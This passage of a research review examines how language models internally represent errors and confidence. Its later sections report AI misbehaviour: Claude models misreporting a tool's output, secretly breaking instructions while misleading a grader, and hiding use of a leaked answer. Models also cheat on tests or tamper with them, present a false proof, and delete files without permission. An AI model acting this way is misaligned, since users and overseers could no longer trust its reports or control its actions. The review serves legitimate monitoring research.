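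In the second, they asked the model to revise its solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only the wrong ones raised it by 1 point. Gemma had likewise fixed few of the arithmetic errors flagged by Sun and colleagues' detector. A model that can't fix an error when told about it probably wouldn't fix it in response to an internal signal either, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether such a signal has any influence.

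The third method was steering. The researchers changed each hidden state **h** along the probe's error direction **w** (a vector of length 1):

**h**′ = **h** − α(**h** · **w**)**w**

This multiplies the component along **w** by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 erases the component, and α = 2 reverses its sign, so 3 becomes −3 and −3 becomes 3. If we ignore the probe's constant, any α above 1 therefore pushes states that look correct towards "error". The strongest setting, α = 8, multiplies the component by −7. It lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 53% to 47% and raised the larger model's from 60% to 64%, but we can't infer much from either change about what would happen if every state moved towards "correct".

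Erasing the component is a cleaner test. Accuracy then went from 53% to 55% in the smaller model and from 60% to 61% in the larger one, which is reasonable evidence that correctness did not depend much on that direction at that layer.

Finally, they copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem, either replacing the existing states or mixing the two. They also tried subtracting the error direction on the same problems.

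| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from a correct solution | 35% | 33% |
| Mix in 30% of the correct solution's states | 52% | 20% |
| Mix in 50% | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

The paper calls patching its strongest test of causality and concludes from the collapse that the signal has no causal role. But subtracting the error direction, the intervention that targets the signal most directly, raised the larger model's accuracy by 14 points. That gain is weak evidence too. The larger model's figures are all close to multiples of 1/15, so the test may have covered only 15 problems, and the gain may be two extra solutions.

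In all four cases, the experiments measured only accuracy. The paper compares the signal to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but not cure it. The signal might still affect how often the model checks its work, but the experiments did not measure this.

### Why a failed patch is weak evidence

A mixture of two working hidden states does not necessarily work. Sun and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B represents digits in a rough circle, with 0 and 5 on opposite sides. The point halfway between them is near the centre, which represents no digit. This would explain why, in the patching results, mixing the states half and half did more damage than replacing them completely.

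*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a general problem. The paper compares natural hidden states with those produced by three common kinds of intervention, and in each case the altered states fell outside the usual distribution. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Successful interventions therefore also call for caution, since an unnatural state may produce the expected behaviour by an unusual route.

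A model can still answer correctly after a whole hidden state is copied into it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) took single hidden states from a model's written-out solutions to school mathematics problems and copied each one into a prompt that asked the same model for only the answer. Without a copied state, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of these prompts correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 19.8%. For more than 99% of the problems, at least one copied state produced the right answer, sometimes when the solution it came from was wrong.

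The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers tried every token at about half of the layers, or well over a thousand attempts for a 100-token solution. A single patch typically worked between a fifth and a third of the time. Random vectors of the same length also worked in 20.7% of the cases where a real state had. Some patches also made the model write out its reasoning, which solves most of these problems even without a patch. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning is too distributed for a transplanted state to help.

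An intervention can also change whether a solution is correct without acting on an error signal. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly. They replayed each solution up to the sign and subtracted a direction that represents "minus". In Llama-3.3-70B, this turned 13 of 14 wrong minus signs into plus signs on new calculus problems. It also made correct minus signs wrong, so the direction represents the sign rather than the mistake.

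The same intervention changed almost nothing in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, although Phi-4 also determines the sign in its last layers. About 15 of those layers contribute to the choice, and the preferred sign leads by a wide margin. A model can therefore depend on information that an edit fails to remove. The error direction that Yuan and colleagues erased might likewise be one of several copies.

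In a small experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) swapped hidden states between right and wrong answers to the same prompt. At the best layer for each direction, inserting a state from a right answer corrected 33% of wrong answers, and inserting a state from a wrong answer made 87.5% of right answers wrong, with 24 trials in each direction. Akarlar concludes that wrong answers are much harder to reverse than right ones. But sampling again gave a right answer only 10.4% of the time, so a patch that only restarted the answer would also make most right answers wrong.

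### A confidence direction that changes backtracking

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, measured the effect that the accuracy tests do not measure. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (R1-Distill). These models often state an answer, write "Wait" or "But", and go over the problem again. In about 87% of the solutions, the model proposed only one answer but stated it five to nine times on average.

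To find a confidence direction, the researchers paused each solution after every proposed answer and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They calculated a rating by averaging the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. They took 100 cases with high ratings and 100 with low ones, and subtracted the average hidden state of the low group from that of the high group.

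Next, they removed the added words and applied the direction at the last token of the proposed answer, just before the model would continue or stop. Adding the direction lowered the probability that the next word was a backtracking word by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. In these runs, the models had not been asked about their confidence, so a direction built from one kind of behaviour affected another, backtracking.

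The direction might simply encode the next word, or how far the solution has got, since confidence tends to rise towards the end. Cheng and colleagues tested both possibilities:

- They built one direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals, and another from cases with a high or low probability of backtracking. Both directions changed backtracking at least about as strongly as the confidence direction did, but had much less effect on confidence ratings. The confidence direction is therefore not just a direction for the word "Wait".
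- They rebuilt the confidence direction from high and low ratings at similar positions in the solutions. This removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

They also rewrote the proposed answer to sound more confident, using a neutral sentence to control for the change in wording. This affected backtracking much less than steering did. The steering experiments lacked a control using a random direction of equal length, which would help because the strongest steering added a vector as long as a typical hidden state and could have disrupted the model generally. General disruption wouldn't easily explain why steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, though.

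The effect lasted when the researchers kept steering at lower strengths for the rest of the solution. Steering upward from a proposal partway through shortened the remaining solution by 1,323 tokens on average and reduced the number of later proposals by about four. Steering downward added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points in any model.

Accuracy changed little partly because the researchers looked for steering strengths that kept it stable. Doubling the strength of downward steering on Qwen3 reduced its accuracy by 41 points. Steering upward from the start of a solution shortened responses by 8% to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026, a hard competition, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%.

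These experiments show that the direction can affect backtracking but, as Cheng and colleagues point out, they don't establish that the models normally use it. Without steering, the reading along the direction was higher at final proposals than at earlier ones in Olmo and Qwen3, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. The correlation was zero in R1-Distill, even though steering worked just as well in that model. In all three models, the reading did correlate with the immediate probability of backtracking.

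It is also unclear how closely the direction tracks errors. The labels were the models' own ratings, and Lu found that a direction can track a model's judgement of itself even when that judgement is wrong. The study is good evidence that a representation related to confidence can influence a later choice, but not that this representation tracks the chance of success.

### Revising more without being right more

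Cheng and colleagues also examined problems on which a model sometimes reached the right answer and sometimes didn't. They steered it after a wrong proposal to see whether it recovered, and after a right proposal to see whether it ended with a wrong answer. Adding up their counts for the three models gives:

| Steering | Wrong proposals that ended right | Right proposals that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
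| Towards low confidence | 136 of 744 (18.3%) | 73 of 652 (11.2%) |
| None | 121 of 744 (16.3%) | 58 of 652 (8.9%) |
| Towards high confidence | 97 of 744 (13.0%) | 45 of 652 (6.9%) |

Lowering confidence produced 15 more recoveries and 15 more losses. It made the models more likely to change their answers, but no better at choosing which ones to change. *Room to Reconsider* found a similar general tendency to switch answers when users challenged a model. Steering can have a large effect on checking and almost none on accuracy because most checks left the answer unchanged, and the recoveries and losses largely cancelled out.

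Steering a model's confidence can likewise change how often it withholds an answer much more than it changes accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with a fifth option to abstain. As they steered the model from low to high confidence, its abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

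However, the researchers built the direction from cases in which Gemma strongly or weakly preferred its best answer to abstaining. We would therefore expect moving along it to change how often Gemma abstains, even if the direction does not represent confidence more generally. The direction from Cheng and colleagues is more informative on this point because its labels were not based on backtracking.

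McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, measured how often a model restarts an answer separately from whether restarting improves it. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards an unrelated subject. In 7.4% of responses, the model broke off with words like "wait, that's not right" and began again. They then switched off 26 hidden-state features that differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Restarts fell to 5.5% of responses, while switching off random features did not reduce them. About half of the restarts improved the answer, whether or not the 26 features were switched off.

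The features therefore contribute to restarts but seem to have little effect on whether the second attempt is better. The restarts also depended heavily on the text. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. The researchers also caused the drift themselves, so it only loosely resembles an ordinary mistake in reasoning.

Changing how much a model reflects can sometimes affect its accuracy. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering models towards reflection generally raised accuracy, while steering them away from it generally lowered accuracy by more. Models that reflected less gave their current answer before they had a chance to correct it. In the backtracking experiments, by contrast, the models had usually already reached their final answer.

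### Checking digits without estimating success

A mechanism that causes a model to report errors may contain no estimate of success. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced how four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge whether short arithmetic solutions are valid. A typical solution states that 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The researchers changed one of the two 13s to another number and asked the model whether the solution was valid.

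The models relied heavily on what the paper calls consistency heads, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the calculated result match those of the final answer. If the text contains "5 + 8 = 16" and then "13 apples", the second digits don't match, and the model can report an error. If both numbers are 16, the digits match even though the sum is wrong.

Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly judged about 60% of pairs of a sound and a faulty solution when only one number in the faulty solution was wrong. When both numbers were wrong in the same way, this fell to 12%, mostly because the model called the faulty solutions valid. The researchers then copied the outputs of six consistency heads from a solution with a visible mismatch into one where both numbers had the same error. This made the model much better at reporting the error, while copying the outputs of six random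 heads did not.

All four models always gave the correct result when asked to complete the equation, but a probe could find that result only in the higher layers, above the consistency heads. A head in a middle layer can read only the representations of earlier tokens at that depth, so it can't use a result that first appears in a higher layer. Adding a hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 1 of the next token improved detection of matching errors by around 81 percentage points. A model that writes out its recalculation as text can return the result to the lower layers without this intervention.

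The researchers inserted all of these errors, which matters more than usual here because a model's own mistakes will tend to be the matching kind that these heads miss. A model that miscalculates 5 + 8 as 16, for example, will normally say that Jane has 16 apples. The heads would respond the same way to a correct answer and to a wrong one that the model had copied from its own working, even though a probe trained on mismatched solutions could score very well and patching the heads would show that the model's verdict depends on them.

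## Developers' reports on their own large models

Outside researchers mostly study open models because they can download them and read their hidden states. Developers can also read the hidden states of their own, larger models. In 2026 Anthropic published several such studies of Claude, a family of models whose sizes it does not disclose. Outsiders cannot repeat these studies directly without access to Claude's hidden states, but they have tried similar experiments on open models.

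### How Anthropic labels hidden states

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a long safety report that accompanied the model's release, uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Here b is a constant and nearly all of the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on are zero. Each direction is called a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts in which its amount is largest and the words it makes more likely. For some concepts, including deception and distress, Anthropic used automatically generated pairs of contrasting texts to search for matching features.

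Anthropic also used attribution graphs, which trace how features led to one another and to an output. It trained a copy of the model, called an activation oracle, to describe a hidden state in words. A "panic" feature may only be active on text that resembles panicked writing, and the oracle may infer a plausible description from the context encoded in the hidden state.

### Computing 24 and writing 48

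In one transcript from training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 and then wrote 48. Its reasoning included "I keep writing 48 by accident" and a remark that a demon had possessed it. The final response derived 24 again but put 48 in the answer box. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing. Anthropic did not see such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use.

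The suspected origin is a faulty answer key. The correct area was 24, but the model had received a higher reward in training for answering 48. An attribution graph traced the written answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem. When applied to a token in the problem, the activation oracle output a description of a classic geometry question whose standard answer is 48. This causal evidence comes from a single transcript.

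Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, revises the explanation. That model also thrashed on things like variable names in code, which have no answer key, so the cause may be memorised sequences in general. Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6.

Several features were active when Opus 4.6 thrashed. One represented panic and anxiety. Another represented apologetic admissions of mistyping or misspeaking and was active in many of the transcripts. A frustration feature was active in some cases of thrashing, and also when the model was stuck without thrashing, for example on an integral that kept reducing to I = I.

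The panic feature would be a poor detector of thrashing. Anthropic estimates that it was active for relevant reasons in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. The figures for Mythos Preview imply that Opus 4.6 thrashed in about 0.03% of transcripts. Even if the feature was active every time the model thrashed, only about one in 15 of the episodes with an active panic feature would have involved thrashing.

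For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged 40 examples and used directions for emotion concepts instead of features. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" moved in the opposite direction. The readings therefore track self-generated errors over time. But the model also writes complaints while it thrashes, and emotion directions would respond to those. A better test would compare readings at the first wrong token, before any complaint, with readings at the same token when it was the intended output.

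The triangle case shows that the model's judgement can differ from what training rewarded. Writing 48 earned the reward, but the model's text treated 48 as a slip. The model still put 48 in the answer box, so the judgement was of little use.

### Output against intention

Thrashing is a conflict between what a model has worked out and what it writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied a similar conflict by changing Claude models' hidden states and measuring how this affected their reports about themselves.

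In one experiment, described in a LessWrong post on the study, the researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When they added a direction representing bread to the hidden states from before the response, the model accepted the word as intentional. The conversation contained the same words in both cases, so the difference must have come from the altered hidden states. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

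The experiment tests whether an output matches an earlier intention, not whether it succeeds. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model's hidden states already favour "Sydney". If the model writes "Sydney", the answer is wrong but matches the intention, so the model has no reason to disown it. If an experimenter replaces the word with "Canberra", the model may disown the right answer. Many failures in long tasks resemble the first case. For example, the agent that settled on the wrong class in Matplotlib's code presumably did what it had intended.

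Outside researchers have repeated a related part of the study, in which a model has to notice that someone has added a concept to its hidden states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect something unusual even when they can't reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete things such as an apple. A model's report that something went wrong may therefore contain little information about what it was.

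### Mistakes the reply did not mention

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive.

An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had computed 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote the reply, attention to that earlier result outweighed attention to the tool's output. But features for deception and false information were also active on the tokens after "491", and the activation oracle described a deceptive response. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions like "are you sure the output is 491?"

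This looks like an evaluation of a finished statement, though the evaluation doesn't appear in the reply. It can't be a simple signal of a wrong answer, because 491 was the right answer and the false claim was about the tool. However, the tool's output and the reply were both in the transcript, so a reader could have found the discrepancy by comparing them. The graph covers one episode of a recurring behaviour.

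For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored training more broadly. It periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based program grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. Because this procedure only finds cases in which a chosen feature is active, it can't measure how many mistakes occurred without activating those features.

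The card includes several individual cases of rule-breaking or questionable workarounds:

| What the model did | What the internal tools showed | What the text revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Used macros after an instruction not to, and added a variable stating that it had used none | Descriptions of a trick to mislead a grader | No mention of a grader |
| Submitted an answer it had seen by accident, with a wider margin to look less suspicious | Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion | The reasoning discussed it, but the model did not disclose it |
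| Emptied some files because it had no tool to delete them | A feature for guilt and shame | It planned the workaround openly |

These signals seem to concern breaking rules more than failing. The leaked answer was accurate, and emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. In the leaked-answer case, which involved an earlier version of the model, the model saw the answer because it had written a database query that was too broad. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, only after the answer appeared. In the macro case, Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model wrote.

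### Desperation as the tests keep failing

The emotion directions come from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. The direction for "desperate", for example, is the average hidden state over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. They took most of their readings from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

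To check that the directions respond to meaning and not just emotional words, the researchers changed only the dose in a message from someone who had taken Tylenol. The reading for fear rose as the dose became dangerous.

Anthropic's summary of the study describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The reading for "desperate" was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model then found a shortcut that worked only because the numbers in the tests shared a mathematical property. The reading subsided once the shortcut passed the tests.

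The model had still not written a function that worked in general. The reading therefore fails the third of the five tests if it is taken as a signal of success at the assigned task, though it could be part of monitoring whether the code passes.

Steering gives some evidence that the direction affects cheating. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." But a model steered towards "desperate" sometimes cheated in composed, methodical prose, so a change in hidden states can alter a later choice without obvious signs in the text.

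Sofroniew and colleagues found that these directions are mostly local. They represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of the assistant's state, though the model could still retrieve earlier representations through attention. A high reading at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model maintains a running estimate of success.

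Anthropic describes two long transcripts in which Mythos Preview repeatedly failed. In one, a command-line tool returned no output in 847 attempts. The model's internal representation of "frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" rose gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. The trouble was also visible in the model's text, since it wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate".

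In the other transcript, the model tried to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. "Desperate" rose during its attempts, fell when it settled for a trivial special case, and spiked when it expressed doubt that this would work. At the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

### Emotion or situation

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that these directions may track the model's situation. Desperate people in stories are usually running out of options. A direction built from such stories could represent having no way forward, and its reading would fall once any way forward appeared, including cheating. Peiris considers the rise in "satisfied" on a false proof hard to explain if the directions represent emotions, since the model had achieved nothing.

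That last point is weak, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. But the situational account is more interesting for outcome-monitoring than the emotional one, because a representation of having no way forward is close to a low estimate of success. The false proof suggests that any such estimate tracks the model's own assessment of its progress, much as Lu's probes tracked the model's assessment of its answer.

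Peiris also points out that Anthropic reported emotion directions but not sparse autoencoder features for the episodes of repeated failure, and the reverse for the episodes of concealment. Applying both methods to the same transcripts would show, for example, whether a feature for cheating becomes active before activation along the "desperate" direction rises.

The effects of steering also vary between settings. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files, without permission. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer such actions. In Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "calm" reduced cheating. These findings are compatible because they concern different models and behaviours, but a monitor that treated calm readings as safe could miss destructive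 actions.

### A similar test on open models

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. The models wrote stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without using emotional words or stating outright how the task was going. The difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of story gave a direction called task badness.

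The researchers tested it with a message stating that a fix had failed N times and that the test run had taken M seconds. Raising N increased the reading up to about ten failures, while raising M produced no comparable increase.

They then gave Qwen coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. Over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the hidden state. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 points. Honest success was impossible in both groups, so their actual prospects can't explain the difference. After the cheating, the reading fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks, but it was still 5.6% at the end of the honest runs. As in Claude, a workaround lowered the reading without solving the problem.

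On one task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the direction at a quarter of the hidden state's size lowered this to 39%, a larger reduction than the researchers got from directions for desperation or impossibility. The model still identified the tests as contradictory but tried honest fixes for longer.

Doubling the strength at which the direction was subtracted ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even just after receiving a message that they had failed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe this as blinding the agent to its failures, which would fit if the direction carries a signal the model needs to register failure. However, subtracting the direction also makes words like "no error" and "finished" more likely, which could produce the false reports directly. Even the weaker subtraction was about ten times the size of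 the natural rise before a hack, and the model's general abilities began to decline at the stronger one.

The pattern was less clear in the other models. In Gemma, the reading rose less before cheating on the impossible tasks, and on a second benchmark it differed between cheating and honest runs only at the moment of cheating. In GPT-OSS, the reading separated cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures.
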